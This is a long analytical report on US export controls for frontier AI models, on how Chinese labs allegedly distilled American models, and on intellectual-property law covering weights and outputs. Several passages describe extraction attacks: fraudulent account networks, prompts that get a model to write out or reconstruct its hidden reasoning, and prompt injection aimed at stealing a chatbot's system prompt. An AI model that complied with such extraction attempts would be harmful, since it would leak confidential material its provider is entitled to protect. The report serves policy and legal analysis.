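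Commerce relaxed the order for Mythos 5 on 26 June. A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement for exports to a list of approved organisations, "including deemed exports and reexports". So Commerce still treated access as an export, even as it allowed more access. By 1 July, Anthropic had announced that the government had lifted the controls on both models.

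The first letter relied on two provisions. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users in particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it finds no precedent for applying section 744.22 to every foreign person, including ordinary chatbot users in countries such as Canada.

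Neither provision determines whether access is an export. An "is informed" letter can add a licence requirement to an export, but it does not make a service an export.

Commerce's best answer may be that a foreign company could distill a model by asking it enough questions to reproduce much of what it does, so giving the company access might amount to releasing the model. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with reconstructing source code, which programmers write and can read, from object code, which computers run and people mostly can't read. A skilled person can do this with a lot of work, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count for more. The comparison works less well abroad, where sending someone object code is an export of software, but even there an API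 customer does not receive the model's object code.

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The bill is some evidence of that, but lawmakers sometimes propose bills simply to remove doubt, and an unpassed bill does not determine how a court must read existing law.

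Members of Congress also questioned the June order. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) describes it as an apparently significant new use of export powers. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls about a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether access is an export. BIS's older opinions are the better guide for now, but providers can no longer be sure that Commerce will follow them.

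### When the answer itself is controlled

A model's answer can contain technology even if the model itself is not exported. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a single answer might count as technology if it gives information necessary to develop a controlled item. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that this approach avoids the argument over "release", since the user clearly receives the answer.

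Suppose an engineer in Shanghai asks an American model how to improve a machine for making advanced chips, and the model supplies settings that work. The control list covers technology for some of these machines. Most such entries, however, cover only information specifically responsible for the machine's controlled performance, which would exclude general advice about vacuum pumps.

Section 734.7 excludes published technology from the EAR, and models learn largely from published text. An answer that repeats a journal article is therefore outside the rules, however useful it is to the engineer. An answer is harder to classify if the model derived it or took it from confidential documents that another user supplied. That information may not already be public, in which case the exclusion would not apply.

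If a model's answer to a customer abroad is controlled, the company running the model has to be responsible for exporting it, since the customer cannot be the exporter. The company has probably never seen the answer. It would have to recognise controlled technology among millions of replies, often without reliable information about who was asking.

Hacking raises the same problem. The control list already covers technology for developing "intrusion software", meaning programs that defeat a computer's protections, with exceptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. Some answers from a model like Fable 5 might fall under that entry, while others would help a company repair its own systems. Commerce could have written a narrower order covering only the controlled answers. Instead, its letter named the two models and identified no controlled item that their answers would help produce.

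### Free speech and secret weights

A licence requirement for publishing software can also conflict with the US First Amendment's protection of free speech. The best-known dispute began in the early 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The government told him he needed an export licence, because it then treated strong encryption as a weapon.

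Bernstein sued, and in 1999 two of three judges on a federal appeals panel ruled in his favour. They held that the licence system, which had by then moved to the EAR, was an unlawful "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to one another. They also objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and too little supervision by the courts.

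The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The appeals court withdrew the decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules first. The withdrawn decision covered only source code and left object code undecided. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the licence rules were valid.

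Weights are more like object code, because people don't read them to learn what their developer thinks. But researchers study published weights to learn how models work, and releasing them can be part of a scientific discussion. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. Judging by the Bernstein ruling, those protections would include clear standards, short deadlines and quick access to a court. Quick access to a court would be difficult under the present system, because the statute behind the EAR exempts BIS from much of the ordinary court review of federal agencies.

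The First Amendment objection has much less force against controls on secret weights. The government stopped Bernstein from telling the public something, but a company that keeps its weights secret is not trying to communicate with the public. A rule against sending the file to a particular foreign buyer is closer to a rule about delivering a machine. The objection is stronger for model answers, which are mostly text. The First Amendment also protects people in the United States who want to receive information, and the June order cut off many of them. Legion has also invoked the exemption for informational materials, which comes from sanctions law.

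Under section 734.7, a developer needs no permission to publish open weights, so the question about them has not reached court. But BIS could narrow that section with a new rule requiring a licence to publish weights, and a developer could then bring a case much like Bernstein's.

### One model, three ways abroad

Suppose an American developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and a Chinese company wants it for ordinary commercial work. The Chinese company is not on the Entity List, and BIS has not sent the developer an "is informed" letter.

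If the developer posts the weights on a public website, the Chinese company can download them without an export licence. The same would have been true under 4E091. The developer can attach its own licence terms to the download, but those are a private matter between the developer and the company.

An intruder might copy weights that the developer keeps secret and sell them to the Chinese company. If BIS had enforced 4E091, sending the file to China would have required a licence. The Chinese company might also have broken the rules by using the weights, because the EAR forbid people to use an item they know was exported illegally. Since November 2026, the theft may not break any export rule if the weights are EAR99, though it would still be a crime under other laws. If the buyer were on the Entity List, sending it the weights without a licence would still violate the EAR, but BIS would have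 to find the intruder to enforce the rule against them.

Finally, the Chinese company might open an API account and ask the model a million questions. BIS expressly chose not to control this when it created 4E091, and its opinions on cloud services indicate that the developer has not exported the model. An answer containing controlled technology could still need a licence. Other answers apparently would not, even if the Chinese company saves them all and uses them to train its own model.

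## How distillation moves capability across a border

A developer that has collected a million answers from a foreign model still has to train its own model on them, which takes several steps and a fair amount of computing power. US officials describe distillation as the core of how leading Chinese companies build their models, while several researchers consider it a useful shortcut that explains only part of those companies' progress.

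### From questions to a trained model

The developer starts by choosing prompts for a skill that the student model lacks, such as repairing a large program. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who trains open models, writes in *How distillation is used today* that finding the prompts is now often the hardest part and a typical set contains about a million. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example, close to those the company saw, that tells its model Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request looks like office work, but Anthropic received tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

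The developer then collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. Many models write out intermediate steps before they reply, but providers usually hide or summarise these "reasoning traces". Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it down, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's actual traces. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of distillers getting full hidden reasoning. At least some of it probably did get out. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement in October that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens after new safeguards. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

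The developer then filters the answers, because a fluent answer can be wrong. They can run generated code to see if it works, or have another model score the text. Reuters describes an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models.

The main training step is supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the developer adjusts the student's weights to reduce

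−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the student gives to each next token. The sum falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial APIs do not reveal enough of the teacher's probabilities for the older form of distillation. He adds that some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

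A stronger model can also act as a judge during reinforcement learning, in which the student model attempts tasks and training makes its better attempts more likely. A judge is useful for work that a program can't check, such as a legal memo, which has to be graded against a list of criteria. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way. Lambert doubts this had much effect, because there were few samples, model graders are unreliable, and the strongest models cost too much to grade every attempt. He thinks DeepSeek was more likely running a small experiment or collecting examples to start building its own grader.

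### What the student gains and what it still needs

*The Distillation Game* (2026) measures how much distillation improves Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The model initially answered 0.76% of problems correctly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on questions and final answers raised its score to 3.43%, while training on reasoning from Gemini, Claude or GPT models raised it to between 52% and 55%. The near-zero starting score suggests that part of the improvement came from learning how to set out a solution at all.

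The student gained much less on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. It scored 1% before training, 11% after training on questions and answers, and 12% to 16% when the training data included the teachers' reasoning. The experiment shows that training on reasoning can transfer far more capability than training on answers alone, but the benefit depends heavily on the task. It is weak evidence about a student with hundreds of billions of parameters that already does mathematics well.

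The developer of such a student mainly avoids trial and error. It does not have to discover from scratch what a good solution to a new kind of task looks like, or pay experts to write thousands of examples. Lambert expects the greatest benefit when a developer enters a field where American models are well ahead, such as research-level physics.

But the developer first needs a capable base model, trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text and code. Reinforcement learning then requires the student model to generate its own attempts, which answers bought from another company cannot replace. Lambert notes that generating these attempts takes most of the computing power at that stage. He expects distillation's share of a model's performance to keep falling as developers do more reinforcement learning.

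### What American companies have reported

After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused the company of distilling OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access limits to collect answers, according to Just Security. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models the same month, according to Lawfare.

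Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. On 23 February 2026, it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. It attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company said, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

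In a 10 June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* puts it at 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September the company had identified further campaigns by seven laboratories in China. The table combines Anthropic's disclosures, with daily averages calculated from the reported periods.

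| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | over 150,000 | no dates given |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | over 3.4 million | no dates given |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | over 13 million | no dates given |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
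| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. According to the company, the laboratories mostly used resellers known as "transfer stations", which hold many accounts and pass on their customers' requests. Some laboratories also bought stored conversations from resellers, or sent their own users' questions to Claude without telling those users. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of such resellers selling access to leading American models in China.

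Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. This evidence, which does not depend on the American companies' logs, confirms that distilling American models has become normal industrial practice in China. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents, which helped them train a smaller model to do the same. But most of the examples are modest, openly described projects, and they do not establish how many answers from American models were used to train a leading model such as Kimi K3.

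### How reliable the counts are

SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report from a US think tank, warns that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's figures. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used its February announcement to argue for chip export controls. It explained that it attributed the traffic by matching network addresses, payment methods and other account data, which in Moonshot's case fitted the public profiles of senior staff. The laboratories were therefore probably involved, but outsiders cannot check how many exchanges came from each.

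The counts may be too high because resellers mix distillation with other customers' requests. They may also be too low because Anthropic cannot count accounts it failed to detect or conversations a laboratory bought from someone else. The counts also do not measure how many exchanges the laboratory kept after filtering.

Lambert called DeepSeek's February total of 150,000 exchanges negligible for a model of DeepSeek's size, and Sokhansanj suggested that it might be close to what every AI company does. Elon Musk had testified that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Anthropic's July figure weakens these arguments for DeepSeek's current work, because at that rate the company would reach 150,000 exchanges in about four hours. However, the activity counted in July cannot explain models DeepSeek had already released,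 and neither figure includes what DeepSeek may have taken from OpenAI or Google.

The July exchanges may also have come from live customer conversations instead of bulk queries. A Reuters report carried by the radio station WDEZ says DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly sent such conversations through Claude. Real conversations show what customers want, but many will be repetitive or easy, so a developer might get more from a much smaller set of carefully chosen tasks.

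### The September 2026 advisory

The US government's fullest account of distillation by Chinese companies is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory published on 8 September 2026 by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and say the companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of these companies' development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

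The release dates of some models on the agencies' list are hard to reconcile with their account. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 the following month. Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out after both, in February 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, all after the period the agencies give.

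The agencies do not say which versions of "R1" and "V3" they mean, but the list makes more sense if the names include later versions. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, released V3.1 in August, and finished V3.2 in December. Of these, only V3.2 could have used much data from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The agencies call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure applies to the original V3. Of the listed models, DeepSeek could have used only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller relative for that version, and the agencies do not estimate how much data it took from them. Even without counting distilled data, the figure understates the cost of developing V3, because DeepSeek excluded earlier research and experiments.

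The lists for other companies have smaller oddities. Moonshot's names one model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and as Nano Banana. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. The agencies may have good intelligence to support their general accusation, but the lists alone don't reliably show which American model contributed to which Chinese one.

### The case of Kimi K3

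Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. Kratsios did not explain how the government got this information (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). China's embassy in Washington called the accusation "entirely unfounded" (The Standard, *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*).

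Moonshot had little time to use Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, and the Commerce Department's order kept it offline from 12 June until about 1 July. That leaves less than three weeks before K3's announcement. At Moonshot's average rate for the period, it could have collected about 4.5 million exchanges in that time if it had used Fable for all of them, which is plenty for fine-tuning. But it would also have had to filter the answers, train on them and test the result. For this reason, Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3.

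Moonshot may well have collected Fable's answers anyway. Anthropic's September report mentions one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model and says nobody was seen trying to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, so the model was presumably Fable. Moonshot could have used such answers in a late round of fine-tuning or saved them for its next model. Earlier Claude models are more likely to have helped K3, since Anthropic had been reporting Moonshot's use of them for months.

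K3's performance does not settle the matter. Moonshot says K3 still trails Fable 5 overall, although The Information reports that it came first on a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena. Arena's chief executive sees K3 as a challenge to the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. But a distilled model can sometimes outperform the model it learned from. Lambert says Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once overtook the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* credits K3's efficiency to changes in its architecture, some of which Moonshot has published. Moonshot would not have learned how to make those changes from text generated by Claude.

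Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using restricted chips, saying it had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had also used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. Selling these Blackwell servers to Moonshot required a licence under the headquarters test, but before the remote-access rule it was much less clear whether renting them from an independent Thai data centre did. According to Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*, BIS has opened a formal investigation into Chinese companies' access to advanced chips.

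If both accusations are true, Moonshot used both answers from American models and large amounts of American hardware. It also needs good hardware to run K3 after training. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* says the model needs GB200 or GB300 systems to run well, at $4 million to $6 million per rack.

### What 16 million exchanges might cost

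Anthropic has not published the number of tokens behind its February figure of 16 million exchanges. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for coding tasks that involve long files. This gives a total of 160 billion to 400 billion tokens.

The price depends on the model and on how much of each exchange is the customer's prompt. Anthropic's list price for its mid-range Sonnet models in 2025 was $3 per million tokens for prompts and $15 for answers. It charged $25 for answers from the larger Claude Opus 4.5. The table applies each price to all the tokens, so the cost of a real mixture of prompts and answers would fall in between.

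| Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | At $3 per million | At $15 per million | At $25 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 160 billion | $0.5 million | $2.4 million | $4 million |
| 25,000 | 400 billion | $1.2 million | $6 million | $10 million |

A distiller may pay less than this. The September advisory describes companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. A distiller using stolen payment details may pay nothing.

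Six million dollars is slightly more than the reported cost of V3's final training run, but small compared with the budget of a company trying to match the leading laboratories. It is 4% of the $150 million Indonesian contract that Moonshot gave up in November. It would pay for about 95 B300 chips for a year at November's rental price of $7.19 per chip per hour.

Buying the answers does not in itself save much hardware time. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that one of its eight-chip H800 servers produced about 14,800 tokens per second. At that speed, seven chips could generate 400 billion tokens in a year. A distiller pays for the quality of the answers, which come from a model it may lack the chips or knowledge to train.

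Training on the answers also takes little computing compared with the rest of the work. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so one pass through another 400 billion would add less than 3% to the computing. The developer still has to do the original training and the reinforcement learning. Distilled answers can therefore replace many experiments and some expensive data, but only a small part of the chips that a leading developer needs.

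The later Alibaba campaign was much larger, at 151 million exchanges. On the same token assumptions, these would contain 1.5 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens and cost between $23 million and $57 million at $15 per million tokens. This is far more text than a fine-tuning set usually contains. Unless the exchanges were much shorter than Lambert assumes, Alibaba either discarded most of them or used them for more than fine-tuning.

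### How much of China's progress it explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also argues that answers from leading models are not the main driver of Chinese progress, though it accepts that they are an efficient way to start training a model to reason.

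The history of the gap gives the official's claim only limited support. Using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks, SCSP estimates that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The September advisory dates the distillation campaigns from "at least late 2024", so they cover only the end of that period. The gap grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while the reported campaigns multiplied. SCSP puts Fable 5 at 163 and K3 at 158.

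Distillation may still have contributed substantially. Chinese developers may have collected American answers earlier than anyone has reported, and the gap between American and Chinese models also depends on how fast American companies improve. In an April cable seen by Reuters, the State Department complicated the official case by saying that covertly distilled models appear comparable on selected benchmarks but do not match the original's full performance. If so, the gap in practical use is wider than the gap in benchmark scores.

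*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, by Lee, Zhou and colleagues, tries to detect distillation in finished models by looking for signs such as contradictions in how a model identifies itself. A Chinese model that calls itself Claude has probably learned from Claude's text, but some of that text could have come from public websites. Such a test also cannot show how much worse the model would have been without that text.

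Some companies probably depend on distillation more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing it would be a temporary setback, and a worse one for independent laboratories than for large technology companies with their own data. Z.AI's delay of GLM-5.5 fits this prediction, since one of Reuters' sources partly blamed American defences.

The next round of Chinese models may give the clearest evidence of how much distillation matters. Anthropic reported in October that, in early results, its safeguards had cut the data distillers obtained by 90% to 99%. If distillation is as central as the US agencies believe, the companies that relied most on Claude should fall behind in 2027. But the remote-access rule took effect only weeks after that report, and a shortage of chips would slow many of the same companies.

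## What intellectual-property law protects in a model

The legal protection for a model depends on what a rival takes. Suppose a company pays an employee of an American provider to copy the provider's weights and source code. US law gives the provider strong claims against that company. Now suppose another company opens accounts with the provider, collects ten million answers and trains its own model on them, a practice called distillation. The provider's best claim may concern how this company got its accounts, because the company has only the answers the provider sent it, and nobody clearly owns those. American officials still often describe distillation as theft.

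### Copyright in the answers

Under US law only a human can be an author, a rule that a court applied to AI-generated material in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Monash Lens, *AI distillation and the law*). *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) explains that the US Copyright Office compares prompts to instructions for a commissioned artist, since the user describes what they want and the machine determines how it is expressed. Text that a model generates from a prompt alone therefore usually has no copyright. A user who adds enough of their own work can get some protection, but it would belong to the user, not the model's developer.

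The cost of building the model doesn't change this, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that hard work alone does not earn a copyright. In January 2025 the Copyright Office also rejected arguments that the law had to change to meet foreign competition, according to Hulse, Newby and colleagues in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*.

Providers' terms generally assign whatever rights they have in a model's answers, "if any", to the user. Anthropic's 2024 consumer terms made this assignment conditional on the user following the rest of the terms, so a distiller who broke them might not receive those rights. This helps Anthropic only if it held a copyright in the answers in the first place.

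Copyright covers expression rather than ways of solving problems, and a student model may have a completely different architecture from its teacher. Both points weaken a provider's alternative argument that the student is itself an unlawful copy of the teacher. If an answer reproduces a page of a novel, any copyright claim would belong to the novelist rather than the provider.

### Copyright in weights and code

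Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect weights either. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers. Weights are also functional, and the copyright statute excludes processes and methods of operation.

The best argument for copyright in model weights is that courts protect object code, which people can't read either, and that an intruder copies the whole file. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while nobody wrote the weights. This seems right for most models, though a developer who selected the training data with unusual care could point to more human choices. In 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to websites hosting its Llama weights, but gave up as copies spread and recipients contested the notices.

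A developer could also claim copyright in its selection of training data and argue that the weights contain that selection. Collecting whatever is available on the internet is unlikely to be creative enough for copyright protection. Arguing that the weights contain the selection would also help the authors who are suing AI companies, because many of them argue that models contain copies of their books.

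Source code is easier to protect because programmers write it. A court still has to exclude everything that is obvious, standard or dictated by function before it compares two programs. In *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (2024), the defendants had copied 84% of a software company's code, but only 27 of the 347 lines that the trial court considered protectable. The appeals court sent the case back because the trial judge had not considered whether the arrangement of the code as a whole deserved protection. If an AI model wrote the code without much human help, the owner has the same authorship problem as with any other model output.

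The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) also forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. This rule could apply to an intruder who breaks the encryption on a provider's source code. It applies poorly to a model's answers, because the provider sends them to the user and most are not protected by copyright. The Copyright Office has also concluded that tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards does not count as bypassing a lock.

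OpenAI has benefited from a narrow reading of the law against bypassing digital locks. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) describes a New York decision that a company does not break this law by ignoring robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages of a website to avoid. A distiller accused of ignoring a similar notice from a provider could cite that decision.

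### Patents

A patent covers a working method, so its owner doesn't have to prove copying or human expression. If a provider has patented part of its model's architecture, a rival that runs the model's stolen weights in the United States probably infringes the patent.

A rival that only collects a model's answers is much less likely to infringe a patent. Infringing a patented method requires carrying out every step in the patent's claims, and a distiller may train a different architecture with its own code. Jenkins (2026), in *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*, points out that a provider would have to show that the new model's internal design falls within the claims, not just that it behaves similarly. Jenkins adds that Google and others hold the patents related to distillation, while Anthropic does not.

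Hulse and colleagues, lawyers at Fenwick, are more optimistic. They suggest patenting the process of generating answers with a new teacher model and training a student model on them. The provider might also claim any student model made by that process. In a study they cite, about four-fifths of patent suits between competitors that reached a finding of infringement ended in a permanent injunction. Such a court order could stop the rival from using the student model at all.

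Such a patent would have several weaknesses. A well-known 2015 paper described distillation, so the new part of the invention would have to be the teacher. The provider would then need to prove that a particular student learned from that teacher, which Hulse and colleagues accept is difficult without reliable watermarks (hidden patterns in the answers). The distiller could also argue that it never carried out the whole process, since the provider's computers generated the answers.

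A US patent on a training process would not directly cover training done in China. US law does let patent owners act against some imported products made abroad with a patented process. But in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), a federal appeals court limited this to physical goods and excluded information, which makes it harder for a provider to use the rule against a downloaded model.

Patents also require the inventor to publish the method in enough detail for others in the field to use it once the patent expires. AI companies that consider secrecy their main advantage may prefer not to tell competitors how their teacher models work.

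### Trade secrets in copied files

Trade-secret law is much better suited to stolen weights. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, which lets owners sue, protects information only if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and others could not readily find it out by proper means. Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, considers that weights and private training methods comfortably meet this test. An outsider who breaks in and copies them uses improper means, as does a company that bribes an employee to copy them.

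Proving what the rival company did is often the harder part. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed a suit in which Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI staff and encouraging them to take confidential information. The complaint identified eight former employees who had moved at around the same time, but no misconduct by OpenAI itself. The judge allowed xAI to amend the complaint.

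An employee can also carry away knowledge that helps a rival distil a model. Tishler imagines an engineer who knows which prompts best bring out a model's special abilities. That knowledge might be a trade secret even if any customer could send each prompt.

### Whether collecting answers takes a secret

A provider has more trouble protecting its model's answers as trade secrets, because it sells them to the public. US law also expressly treats reverse engineering as a proper way to learn a trade secret. A company may buy a competitor's machine, take it apart and build its own. A distiller can argue that it did much the same by paying for an account and studying how the model responds.

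*Compulife* is the strongest authority for the provider. Compulife's software looked up life-insurance prices in an encrypted database, and anyone could get individual quotes through its website. A group of competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days, according to Tishler. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted in 2020 that any single quote was public. But it reasoned that taking so many might be improper even if taking a few was not, because "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could" (quoted in Proskauer's *Wholesale scraping of public data may be trade secret misappropriation*, 2020).

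After a second trial, the same court upheld the trade-secret judgment in 2024. The defendants had to pay about $184,000 in compensation and $368,000 in punitive damages. Judge Brasher noted that conduct can be improper without breaking any other law. Compulife did not have to show what share of the database the defendants had taken, because they had taken enough to threaten Compulife's business.

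The reported distillation campaigns resemble this case in scale. Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's later campaign, more than three times the number of quotes in Compulife. But the comparison depends on treating many accounts as one user. In the earlier Alibaba campaign, 28.8 million exchanges came from almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days, or about 26 per account each day, a number a person could easily type. Anthropic would have to prove that one company controlled the accounts before it could argue that no human could have asked so many questions.

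The more serious difference is that each of Compulife's quotes came directly from its secret database, so with enough quotes the competitors had a large part of the database. A million answers from Claude contain none of Claude's weights, and a student model trained on them ends up with different weights. Compulife's competitors had also copied the order of its code to make their bot work, and one of them had lied to obtain the software. Sokhansanj therefore regards the case as the outer limit of trade-secret law, while Tishler says one could easily see a court applying it to distillation.

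The false accounts help the provider argue that the information was acquired by improper means, because the federal statute lists misrepresentation among them. But lying to get information that is not secret doesn't make it a trade secret. The Eleventh Circuit's rulings bind only federal courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, so a judge in California could decline to follow them.

### The OpenEvidence suits

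OpenEvidence, an American company with a chatbot for medical professionals, came closest to getting a court to decide how these rules apply to a language model. In 2025 it sued three competitors over "prompt injection", the use of inputs written to make a model ignore its instructions. It said they had tried to obtain its system prompt, the hidden text that tells the chatbot how to behave. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence accused the Canadian company Pathway of posing as a medical provider in Florida to gain access. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* describes a similar suit against Doximity, based on trade-secret law, the CFAA and the DMCA.

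Pathway (2025) asked the court to dismiss OpenEvidence's case, arguing that OpenEvidence had not identified any trade secret and that the CFAA does not apply to public websites. The law firm Troutman (2025) raised the more basic question of whether information can still be secret if anyone can get it from the model with the right prompt. Terms of service may not help much. In Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit*, the legal scholar Camilla Hrdy says a ban on reverse engineering does not make a publicly released AI system hard to figure out.

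None of the three suits led to a verdict. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case in October 2025 after Doximity bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It settled with Veracity Health a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, reports that the last case ended in October 2026. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) says the Pathway dispute left open whether such information is "readily ascertainable", and therefore not a trade secret.

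OpenEvidence had a better argument about secrecy than most providers would have against a distiller, because its system prompt was a particular text that no user was supposed to see, while ordinary answers are what customers pay for. Anthropic's nearest equivalent would be Claude's hidden reasoning, at least some of which distillers have probably obtained. A suit limited to that reasoning would be stronger than one about every answer. But a model that explains a finished answer on request may be writing a new explanation rather than revealing the hidden one.

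### Learned behaviour as the secret

Tishler sets out another theory that avoids some of these problems. The trade secret would be everything the model has learned, taken as a whole. The provider spent billions of dollars on it and chose to offer only controlled access. No single answer reveals the secret, but a distiller who collects enough of them gets much of the secret's value.

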